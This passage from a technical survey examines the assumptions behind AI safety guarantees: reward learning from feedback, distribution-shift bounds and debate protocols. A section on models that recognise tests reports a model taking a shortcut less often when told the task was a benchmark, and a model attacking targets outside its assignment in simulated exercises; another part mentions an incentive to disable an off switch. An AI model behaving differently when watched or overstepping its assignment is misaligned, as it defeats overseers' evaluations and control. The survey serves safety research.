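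A correct model of a rational person may not be enough either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a system can have an incentive to disable its off switch when it and the person each see only part of the situation.

### Ambiguity that does not matter

Defenders of learning from feedback can reply that a system does not need to know someone's exact reward function. For example, multiplying every reward by 10 changes no decision. Skalse and Abate identified all the changes that leave the ranking of policies the same: multiplication by a positive number, potential shaping with the right discount factor, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average reward. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) builds on this reply by working out which reward functions produce the same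 comparisons and then examining which guarantees still hold despite the ambiguity.

The reply is correct for these changes, but only while the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate showed that none of the standard rules can guarantee that a learned reward still leads to the right policies once actions have different effects. Suppose someone puts the kettle on. If they want tea, boiling water is the only good first step, but if they want any hot drink, heating milk is equally good. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the chance that they want tea is now only two-thirds, even if they never make mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a general lemma of this kind. The remaining doubt is harmless while there is water, but it matters if the water runs out, because heating milk would help only if they want any hot drink.

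Other ambiguities, including reversed values and the hidden installation errors, are harmful from the start. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) allows feedback to depart from the ideal rule and proves a bound on regret that grows with the total departure. This is better than assuming a perfect rule, but somebody still has to set a limit on the departure. Feedback alone cannot supply that limit, because measuring the departure requires knowing the true values.

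### Partial tests of the rule

The simplest test is to ask raters the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. The figure was 74% when the first preference was strong and 59% when it was slight. The sample is small, and the overall result is consistent with noisy rationality, since a rater who picks one response with probability 80% each time will make the same choice twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

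Changing the wording or order of a question is a harder test, because a real preference should stay the same. People often choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% death rate. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings of contested or unfamiliar material do not express a settled view. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This is strong evidence that the choice of raters matters, but it does not show that the remaining raters are right.

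Consistency tests also miss errors that a rater makes every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This rater passes the test by answering repeated questions the same way.

Developers can also try to get people to follow the assumed rule. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that rewording the question moved people's answers towards whichever of three rules the experimenters had chosen, and that training people in a rule improved the learned rewards. As with randomised smoothing, making an assumption true by design can be easier than checking it. The result also shows that the rule people follow depends on the interface, so evidence for a rule from one questionnaire may not apply to another.

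Ordinary feedback doesn't come with a known goal against which to check an inferred reward function. An experimenter can supply one by assigning people a goal, then infer a reward function from their behaviour and compare the two. This can reveal a bad inference rule, but a good result extends to people's own values only if they pursue those values the same way they pursue an assigned goal.

Different kinds of feedback can be used to check one another because each has different gaps. In a grid world with a known reward, *MAVRL* (2026) found that demonstrations gave good reward estimates along the expert's path but little information elsewhere. Ratings identified the goal but not its surroundings, stop signals marked what to avoid, and comparisons covered more ground but overrated places on the way to the goal. Combining all four gave a close estimate of the true reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment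 Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a full set of comparisons leaves less ambiguity than demonstrations or corrections, because raters can compare any two courses of action, not just those with the same starting point.

Comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of the values behind them. If each text has an average value and a spread of opinion around it, multiplying all the averages and spreads by 10 leaves every comparison the same. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) sets the scale by adding two absolute questions. Suppose "acceptable" means a value above 0 and "excellent" means above 1. If 98% of judgements call a text acceptable and 84% call it excellent, a bell curve fits only with an average of about 2 and a spread of about 1.

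If two kinds of feedback imply different values, at least one of the rules for inferring values from feedback is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the rules may be wrong in the same way. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations, as choices from different sets of options. One theory of choice covers them all, so an error in that theory could affect all six. Different kinds of feedback can also miss the same information. A rater who cannot see that an installation failed will prefer a log with no error message to one that has one, give it a better rating and see no reason to press stop.

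## Bounded distribution shift, the assumption that use resembles testing

Developers measure an AI system's error rate on one set of cases and then use the system on another. A guarantee based on that measurement needs a limit on distribution shift, the difference between the two sets. The 3/n rule, for instance, assumes no shift.

### Four versions of the assumption

Let P be the distribution of test cases and Q the distribution of cases in use. Each case has an input x, such as a medical scan, and an outcome y, such as whether the patient has cancer. Theorems use four main versions of the assumption, listed here roughly from strongest to weakest:

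- **Identical distributions.** Every case, in testing and in use, is an independent draw from the same distribution, so P = Q.
- **Exchangeability.** The order of the cases carries no information, so every ordering of the test cases and later cases together is equally probable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because each card changes what can come next.
- **Covariate shift.** The inputs may change, but any given input still has the same outcome probabilities. A hospital may start to see older patients, as long as a scan that used to mean a 10% chance of cancer still does.
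- **Bounded shift.** Inputs and outcomes may both change, but Q stays within a stated distance ρ (rho) of P.

The order is only rough because covariate shift does not limit how much the input distribution can change. Covariate shift is also hard to refute because it is the claim that the outcome is independent of the setting (testing or use) given the input, so Shah and Peters's theorem applies if the inputs vary continuously.

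### The total variation bound

The simplest bound uses the total variation distance, TV(P, Q), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event.

1. Let E be the event that the system makes an error. Its probability is P(E) in testing and Q(E) in use.
2. E is one of the events that the distance covers, so Q(E) − P(E) ≤ TV(P, Q).
3. If TV(P, Q) ≤ ρ, then Q(E) ≤ P(E) + ρ.

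With a measured error rate of 0.1% and an assumed distance ρ of 5%, the bound is 5.1%. Nearly all of it comes from the assumption, so even perfect test results would lower it only to 5%. The bound is not too cautious, because the error rate would be about 5.1% if 5% of the cases in use were of a new kind that the system always gets wrong. To guarantee an error rate below one in a million, a developer would have to know that ρ is below one in a million.

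### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a margin of error to any model's forecasts, such as forecasts of a delivery robot's stopping distance, however bad the model is. It assumes only that the data are exchangeable.

1. Run 99 test stops and record the size of the forecast error in each.
2. Sort the errors and take the 95th smallest, say 0.4 metres.
3. For the next stop, predict a distance within 0.4 metres of the model's forecast.

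If the 100 stops are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is therefore among the 95 smallest with probability 95% (or more, if there are ties). The proof does not require a smoothness condition or a true hypothesis.

The 95% is an average over all stops. If 5% of stops are on wet roads, the margin could be right on every dry road and wrong on every wet one. If the rainy season then raises that share to 30%, the margin would be right only 70% of the time.

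*Available Guardrails* (2026) measured a similar effect in a classifier that can decline to answer. In the evaluation pool, 6.25% of requests were outside the classifier's scope. When that share was 30%, only 75.3% of the answers given under the old settings were correct.

### Reweighting the test cases

Under covariate shift, a developer can correct for the change by weighting each test case by Q(x)/P(x). Suppose 90% of test requests are short, with an error rate of 0.1%, and 10% are long, with an error rate of 2%. The overall error rate is 0.29%. If half the requests in use are long, each short test case gets a weight of about 0.56 and each long one a weight of 5, and the corrected rate is 1.05%. The method cannot help with a kind of request that never occurred in testing, because P(x) is zero for it.

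In the *Available Guardrails* experiment, exact reweighting raised the share of correct answers to 93.5%, but the classifier then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the outcomes changed but the inputs did not, the weights contained no information about the change. Recalibrating with fresh labels helped when this change was weaker, though the classifier answered about half as often. When the change was stronger, the recalibrated classifier declined every request.

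*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) reports that its certificate was always valid on three data sets where the overall rate of positive outcomes stayed the same. On three others, where that rate moved by 6, 14 and 42 percentage points, the certificate was valid 40%, 30% and 0% of the time. A developer without labelled data from use could not have told the two groups apart.

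### The domain adaptation bound

In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a bound that doesn't assume covariate shift. Let h be a yes-or-no classifier from a set H. Then

error_Q(h) ≤ error_P(h) + D + λ.

D is the largest change, between testing and use, in how often any two classifiers in H disagree. λ is the smallest total of error_P and error_Q that any single classifier in H achieves. The proof compares h with that best classifier, h*:

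1. Whenever h is wrong in use, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So error_Q(h) is at most error_Q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement in use.
2. Their rate of disagreement in use is at most D higher than in testing.
3. When they disagree in testing, one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement there is at most error_P(h) + error_P(h*).
4. Adding these up gives error_P(h) + D, plus the two errors of h*, which total λ.

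D depends only on how classifiers respond to inputs, so a developer can estimate it from unlabelled cases. λ also depends on the right answers in use. Suppose the inputs stay the same but every right answer reverses. Then D is 0, and every classifier is wrong in use exactly where it was right in testing, so λ is 1 and the bound allows any error rate. A developer with only unlabelled data could not tell this case from one in which nothing had changed and λ was 0. A developer who collects enough labels from use to estimate λ could use them to measure the error rate of h directly.

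### Where ρ comes from

Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, aim for a bound in which a developer can compute or observe every term. They avoid λ by assuming covariate shift, and they measure the change in inputs with the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every photograph becomes slightly darker, the total variation distance can be 100% while the Wasserstein distance is tiny. Their bound is

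error_Q ≤ error_P + ρ · L,

where error now means average loss, and L limits how fast the loss can change as the input changes. They calculate L from the loss function and the network's weights. With ρ = 0.02 and L = 5, the shift adds at most 0.1.

However, the theorem is false as stated. Suppose food is safe below 5 degrees and unsafe above, and a system labels it safe at every temperature. Its output never changes, so L is 0. In testing, 99.9% of refrigerators are at 4.9 degrees and the rest are at 5.1, so the error rate is 0.1%. In use, they are all at 5.1. The inputs have moved by about 0.2 degrees and covariate shift holds, but the error rate is now 100%, while the bound is still 0.1%. The proof compares the system's outputs at two inputs but uses the outcome probabilities of only one of them. Repairing it requires also assuming that outcomes vary smoothly with inputs, and the network's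 weights contain no information about whether they do.

Even a repaired bound needs a value for ρ. Gokavarapu and colleagues allow the designer either to choose it or to estimate an upper limit from data. If the designer chooses ρ, users know how much shift the guarantee covers, but not how much will occur. Estimating the limit requires inputs from actual use, which do not exist before release. With many variables, it also requires an impractical amount of data. In ten dimensions, halving the error of the usual estimate can take about 1,000 times as much.

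Experience with small shifts may not help with larger ones. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) fitted the constants in a certification formula at one intensity of shift and applied them to three stronger ones. The typical error grew from a factor of 1.24 to a factor of 3.40. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026), which deals with changing market conditions, proves that a valid certificate must allow for the least favourable future consistent with the data, even if the future turns out like the past.

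Distributionally robust training uses ρ earlier, to look for the model with the lowest worst-case loss over every distribution within ρ of the training data. Suppose model A makes errors on 1% of summer cases and 9% of winter cases, model B makes errors on 3% of both, and 10% of the training cases are from winter. Model A has the lower average, 1.8%. If the winter share could rise by 30 percentage points, A's worst case is 4.2% and robust training picks B. If it could rise by only 10 points, A's worst case is 2.6% and robust training picks A. The choice of model therefore depends on the size of the shift allowed for, which the training data do not supply, and neither model is protected against a kind of change that was left out of the analysis, such as a new camera.

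### Optimisation moves the system away from its data

Training a language model on a learned reward shifts the distribution of its responses, even if the outside world stays the same. Suppose a reward model overrates one kind of response by 100 and scores all others perfectly. If that kind makes up 0.1% of the reward model's training data, its average error on that data is 0.1. A language model trained to maximise the reward may give that kind of response every time, which raises the average error to 100. Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that low error on the training distribution does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. KL penalties restrict the shift but can still allow large errors when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

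*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why more data of the same kind may not help. A reward model is usually misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent human preferences exactly. With unlimited data it finds the best approximation for the original model's responses, but a different approximation becomes the best one as training changes those responses. This argument would not hold if the reward model could represent the preferences exactly, because unlimited data covering every response would then make it correct for both the original and the changed responses.

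Ackermann and colleagues correct for the shift by reweighting the raters' comparisons. The method suits this case unusually well because developers have both language models and can calculate exactly how much more likely each response has become. In experiments on summaries and chatbot replies, the correction improved the final model. But the weights can become very large. If each of the 100 tokens (pieces of text) in a response becomes 1.1 times as likely, the whole response becomes about 14,000 times as likely, and a comparison between two such responses gets a weight of about 190 million. The error bound they prove is proportional to the largest weight.

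*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a reward model by the true reward of the policy it produces, so the evaluation does not rely on the original distribution. This is the right quantity for safety, but measuring it in practice requires new human judgements of that policy.

Systems that modify themselves have a similar problem. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies a classifier that accepts or rejects each proposed modification. Under common schedules for reducing risk, a classifier that keeps the expected number of unsafe acceptances finite also accepts only finitely many improvements on average. The main theorems assume that the distributions of safe and unsafe modifications don't change from step to step. Without that assumption, the proof needs a fixed limit on the divergence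 between the two distributions at every step. A violation would weaken this impossibility result rather than a safety guarantee.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Test results may not determine how a system behaves outside the tests, even if its developers never optimise it for them. D'Amour and colleagues described this problem in 2020 and called it underspecification. They trained models that differed only in random choices, such as their starting weights. Models with nearly equal test scores could perform very differently on changed inputs, such as medical images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

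For a system that acts, the difference can lie in its goal. Suppose we train a robot to fetch a cup, and the cup is on the table in 99.9% of training rooms. A robot that always goes to the table gets 99.9% of the possible reward. Training that accepts anything within 0.1% of the best possible average reward could produce this robot, which would fail in a house where people keep cups in a cupboard.

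*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward permits such failures and that training for minimax regret rules them out. Minimax regret scores a policy on the mix of situations in which it falls furthest short of the best possible result. The table-seeking robot does as badly as possible in rooms where the cup is elsewhere, so it cannot come close to the minimax regret optimum. The method still requires such rooms to be among the situations that training can choose from, much as a world model must cover what can happen.

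### Models that recognise tests

A language model can behave differently because it is being tested, even though the distance between test inputs and real ones may be small. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong writer peralice reported an example. In a task that offered a tempting shortcut, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding an eleven-word sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% without the sentence and 53% with it). The result comes from one task, and peralice calls the work tentative. But if a single sentence can have this effect, prompts with nearly the same text can produce very different behaviour, and a Wasserstein bound would need a very large L.

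In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed each model 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from public records of real use, and asked which kind each was. They scored the answers by AUROC, roughly the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each family of commercial models, the newest did best.

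These figures make the total variation bound almost useless. If the distance between two distributions is J, no method of telling them apart can achieve an AUROC above 1/2 + J − J²/2. An AUROC of 0.89 therefore requires a distance of at least 0.53, so a measured error rate of 0.1% would give a bound of about 53%. The calculation applies to public transcripts, which may not resemble any company's real traffic. Li and colleagues found that the style of the model that wrote a transcript affected the answers. Their study also had to assume the models answered honestly.

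Recognising a test when asked is different from noticing one unprompted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, includes tests by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception. Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned.

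Low rates of stated awareness are hard to interpret too. According to Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, mentioned alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the rate might be lower because the model is less aware or because its awareness is less visible. Looking inside the model can help. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models, and for all six the classifiers could distinguish test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

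Anthropic has used interpretability tools to look for cases where evaluation awareness affects a model's choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that a judge model found such a connection in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

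The direction is uncertain because a model may behave better when it thinks someone is watching, or worse when it thinks its environment is simulated. In simulated security exercises, the British government's AISI found that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the test exaggerates the danger. But AISI points out that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

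Some research suggests that the effect is often small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test. But it also reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the tests. A small average effect would be reassuring about most models, but a guarantee needs a limit on the effect for the particular model and behaviour it covers. The Fable result shows that one version can react strongly when the previous one did not.

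### Measuring the shift

The most direct partial test is to train a classifier to tell test cases from cases in use. If it is right 80% of the time on an equal mix of fresh cases, the total variation distance is at least 60%. If it does no better than chance, the distance could still be large. For example, test cases could be drawn evenly from a vast set of possible inputs, and cases in use evenly from only half of that set, chosen without any simple pattern. The distance would be 50%, but no feasible sample would reveal it. Data can therefore give a lower bound on total variation distance but not a useful upper bound, unless a further assumption rules out such cases.

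Developers can also reduce the shift by building tests from real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes replaying earlier user conversations through a new model to forecast how often it will misbehave. After release, the company compares the forecasts with the observed rates. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a forecast based on deliberately difficult prompts.

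Replay is harder for agents, because the simulation has to reproduce files and software tools as well as conversations. For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. A judge model compared each replay with the original and mistook the replay for the real one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected if they were indistinguishable. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of replays, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so part of the difference may be due to Astra itself.

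The replay produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the reduction was similar when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model mentioned a test. No flags indicated a broader misaligned plan, so by the 3/n rule the rate of such flags would be below about one in 18,000 if future tasks were independent draws from the same distribution. OpenAI cautions that internal tasks differ from outside customers' tasks. People may also give a more capable model different work, and replaying old tasks cannot show that change.

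Sampling after release measures the error rate on the cases the system actually handles, without assuming anything about how they differ from the test cases, but it takes time. Suppose a system handles a million cases a day, auditors check 1,000 of them at random, and the failure rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. After ten days the auditors expect to have found 20 failures instead of 10. An alarm set at 16 failures would sound about 84% of the time, and about 5% of the time if nothing had changed. Over those ten days the system causes about 10,000 extra failures. In the *Available Guardrails* experiments, monitoring with 2,000 checks detected a 2.5% change in outcomes only 11.3% of the time. Such delays are tolerable where single errors do little damage, and there developers can also keep training the system on the new cases.

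## Debate protocols and the assumption that honesty wins

Auditing a sample of a system's outputs works only if the auditors can recognise a failure. They may not be able to when the output is a very long proof or a plan that depends on specialist knowledge. Debate is a proposal for such cases in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, and theorists try to prove that honesty is the winning strategy. Their theorems differ in how much they assume about the debaters' abilities and about the arguments available to an honest debater.

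### The original game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game in which two debaters each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question. If the claim is true, they hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth in every equilibrium.

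Their theorem concerns an idealised game in which the judge is a fast algorithm and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Optimal play then gives the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomically long time. Counting prime numbers is an example:

1. Alice claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are really 168. She also has to say how many of them are at most 500.
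2. Her counts for the two halves must add up to 169, so at least one is wrong. Bob names that half.
3. Alice splits it again, and they continue until one number is left.
4. The judge checks whether that number is prime.

Ten rounds are enough for numbers up to 1,000, and about 330 for numbers up to 10^100. The judge only has to do addition and subtraction and test one number. But in every round, Bob has to know which half is wrong. For numbers up to 10^100, the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 10^50 steps.

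*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) was an early attempt to model when honesty wins. The most damaging problem for the original theorem appeared a year later.

### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limited computing power, which a liar can exploit. Suppose x is the product of two secret primes of more than 300 digits each. A fast test shows that x is not prime, so both debaters know that it has a factor. No known fast method finds the factor, and the RSA encryption system relies on this difficulty. Alice can still defend the claim that x is prime:

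1. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x.
2. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which one, so he has to guess.
3. Alice divides the range he picks into ten smaller ranges, and so on.
4. The judge tests the single number left at the end. It almost certainly doesn't divide x, so Alice wins.

Bob would find a factor by guessing in fewer than one in 10^300 debates. Alice has given an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument split into steps so that both debaters know it has a flaw but neither can find it with a feasible amount of computation. This is consistent with the 2018 theorem, because Bob could factor x if he had unlimited computing power.

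*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) notes that obfuscation also emerged naturally in earlier experiments, so a judge who learned to distrust arguments about factors could still face it. People in those experiments debated physics problems, and honest arguments could be just as long as dishonest ones. Whether the argument was honest or dishonest, the judge heard one debater say that every step was right and the other say that there must be a mistake somewhere. Rejecting every such argument would have meant rejecting many good ones.

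### Writing out the whole argument

Alice cannot obfuscate if she has to write out every step of her argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses this in a protocol where Alice writes a complete argument, Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and a human judge checks only that step, however long the argument is. If the argument contains a mistake, Bob can find it by going through the steps himself, so the honest side needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

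In the factoring example, Alice would have to show that each of more than 10^300 numbers fails to divide x, so she could never finish her false argument. But the requirement also excludes honest answers whose full justification is too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's own computation may be short while the version that people could check is far too long to write out. This is why a recursive debate, which explores only a small part of the argument, is desirable.

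Human judgments are also uncertain, so the 2023 paper has a second protocol in which Alice states a probability for each step. For example, in a review of studies on caffeine and learning, she might say that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in one study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks raters, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in many steps could add up, so the theorem requires a Lipschitz condition, meaning that if every judgment's probability changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. Suppose a conclusion requires 100 separate judgments all to be "yes". Raising the chance of "no" from 0 to 0.1% for each lowers the probability of the conclusion by nearly 10 percentage points, so K is about 100. The number of human judgments needed to settle a dispute grows with K² and not with the length of the argument, but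 it can still be large. The paper's formula gives about 20 million judgments for K = 1 and 2 billion for K = 10. The proof was not optimized to reduce these numbers, and a version that the researchers checked with the proof checker Lean has different constants.

### Prover-estimator debate

In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to recursive debate and gave the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, defends an answer and chooses which part of her argument to examine. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true and never has to find a flaw.

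1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small starting reward if a random draw with Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim in turn, and a random draw with that probability marks it true or false. Bob sees each result before he gives the next probability.
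4. A fixed rule determines what the marked sub-claims imply about the claim. Suppose Bob gave the claim 90%, but his probabilities for the sub-claims imply 60%. If Alice said "too high", she gains an average of 0.3 times the stake for that round. If she said "too low", she loses the same amount.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the next round repeats steps 2 to 4 with a higher stake.
6. In the last round, human judgment replaces the fixed rule.

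This gives Bob a good reply to the argument about factors. He says that x is certainly not prime and that exactly one of the ten ranges contains its smaller factor, with each range equally likely. He therefore gives each of Alice's sub-claims a 90% chance of being true. If she picks one and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing.

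The general theorem is that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can give probabilities that she cannot distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions. This Bob needs only a limited multiple of Alice's computing power, but the multiple includes a factor of at least 4^q, where q is the number of sub-claims in each step, which is about a million for ten sub-claims. The proof constructs Bob by starting with even odds and repeatedly correcting any error that Alice could detect. Each correction uses the true answers, so nobody could carry out the construction in practice. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him.

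For an honest Alice to win, two further conditions must hold. One is provability, which means she can correctly answer every sub-question in her argument as well as the main question. A system that recognises a good chess move by intuition, but cannot say who is winning after each reply, would not meet this condition.

The other condition is stability, which means that small error rates in the sub-claims cause only small error rates in the conclusion. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 sub-claims, all of them true, and Bob says that exactly one is false but he doesn't know which. He is completely wrong about the claim but only one percentage point off on each sub-claim, so Alice can expose almost no error. His reply has the same form as his honest reply to the obfuscated argument, so the protocol does not distinguish the two cases, and Alice earns little in either.

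Let ρ now stand for the largest factor by which errors can grow from the sub-claims to the conclusion. If ρ is 4 and Bob is 40 points off on the main claim, he must be at least 10 points off on some sub-claim, and at least 2.5 points off on some sub-claim of that one. The stakes rise by a factor of 4 each round, so the penalty for lying never shrinks. With d rounds of splitting, an honest Alice earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1).

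### Measuring stability

The smallest ρ that works is a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which computer scientists had already studied for other reasons. Take a rule for combining sub-answers and a particular list of answers. Call a set B of those answers decisive if reversing all of them reverses the conclusion. The sensitivity is the largest possible value of

Σ_B w_B, subject to Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ 1 for every answer i,

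where each w_B is at least zero and B ranges over the decisive sets. Apart from scale, w_B is the probability that exactly the answers in B are wrong. The condition limits how often each individual answer is wrong, and the sum measures how often the conclusion is.

Suppose people accept a claim if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. Reversing the majority requires 17 of the 66 to be wrong. If a random 17 are wrong, each supporting study has a 26% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 4. For a two-thirds majority, the sensitivity approaches 4 as the number of studies grows. If only 50 of the 99 studies support the claim, one random error among them reverses the majority. Each supporting study then has a 2% chance of being wrong, so the sensitivity is 50. If a conclusion needs all of n sub-claims to be true, its sensitivity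 is n.

### The definition that had to change

The 2025 version of the prover-estimator theorem was wrong because it used a different definition of stability. That definition limited Bob's error on each sub-claim given the results of the earlier draws, when it should have limited his error averaged over the possible results of those draws.

The difference matters when errors occur together. Suppose all 99 studies support a claim, and Bob says there is a 10% chance that they are all wrong and a 90% chance that they are all right. Overall, he is 10 points off on each study and on the majority. But once a draw has marked the first study wrong, he gives the second no chance of being right, which is an error of 100 points. The old definition covered only errors that stay small whatever the earlier draws were. If each study had at most a 10% chance of being wrong whatever the earlier draws were,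 the chance that 50 or more were wrong would be practically zero.

Under the old definition, errors could therefore shrink from one level to the next, and the theorem assumed that they at least halved (ρ = 1/2). But the protocol lets Bob's errors coincide, in which case they need not shrink. Under the correct definition, ρ is at least 1 whenever reversing some of the sub-answers would reverse the conclusion.

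Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a correction in July 2026, about a year after the original paper. The mistake affected only the guarantee that an honest Alice will be rewarded, because the limit on a dishonest Alice's reward doesn't depend on stability. Nobody could have found the mistake by testing debaters' behaviour against the stated condition, because the condition was wrong.

### Rejecting sensitive arguments

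*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) makes sensitivity part of the protocol's rules. Alice must keep the sensitivity of every step at or below an agreed limit, ρ, and Bob can win by showing that she exceeded it.

1. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. She loses if her answers do not imply what she said about the claim.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of this step. If it is above ρ, Alice loses immediately.
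3. Otherwise, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, chosen so that every decisive set has a total weight of at least 1 and the sum of all the weights is as small as possible. He picks a sub-claim at random, in proportion to the weights.
4. They repeat the process with that sub-claim. After d levels, a human judges the claim that is left, and Alice wins if her answer matches the human's.

The smallest possible sum of the weights equals the sensitivity, by a standard result about optimisation problems of this kind. This leads to a short proof that Bob can catch a lie:

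1. Suppose Alice's answer about the current claim is wrong. Her sub-answers imply it, so some of them must be wrong too.
2. Correcting all the wrong sub-answers would reverse the conclusion, so they form a decisive set. Their total weight is at least 1.
3. All the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a wrong sub-answer with probability at least 1/ρ, even though he doesn't know which ones are wrong.
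4. The same is true at every level, so the judge catches Alice with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

If Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support a claim that most of them do not, at least 17 of the 66 reports must be false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding a false one. With a sensitivity of 4 and five levels, Bob catches a lie in each debate with probability at least 1/1,024. About 3,070 debates are enough to catch it with 95% probability, even though the full argument could have 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, claims at the lowest level. An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument never loses, so one loss is enough to reject her answer.

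Bob's task is much easier than in the earlier protocols. He needs to understand how the sub-claims support the conclusion, but he doesn't need to judge whether they are true. For a simple rule such as a majority vote, an ordinary computer program could do his job.

### Why a better protocol needs another assumption

Li and colleagues also proved that debate can't avoid needing about ρ^d questions if human judgment is a black box, meaning that the only way to learn what a human would say about a question is to ask or predict the answer to that question. Suppose an argument has d levels, every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and all the questions at the bottom are different. Bob and the judge work together and ask m of these questions. Whichever way they choose them, there is some set of bottom answers that would reverse the main answer if they were all reversed, and Bob and the judge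 have at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking about any of them. They therefore have at most that chance of telling the world with the original answers from the world with the reversed ones. To be right 95% of the time in both worlds, they need at least 0.9ρ^d questions, or about 920 when ρ is 4 and d is 5.

The limit counts Bob's predictions of human judgments as well as the judgments themselves. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies the judge's work separately, measuring it as the smallest number of bits of a debate that the judge must inspect. The doubly-efficient protocol needs only one human judgment in the simplest case, but its debaters must go through the whole argument. Reducing the judge's work therefore does not solve the problem of finding the flaw.

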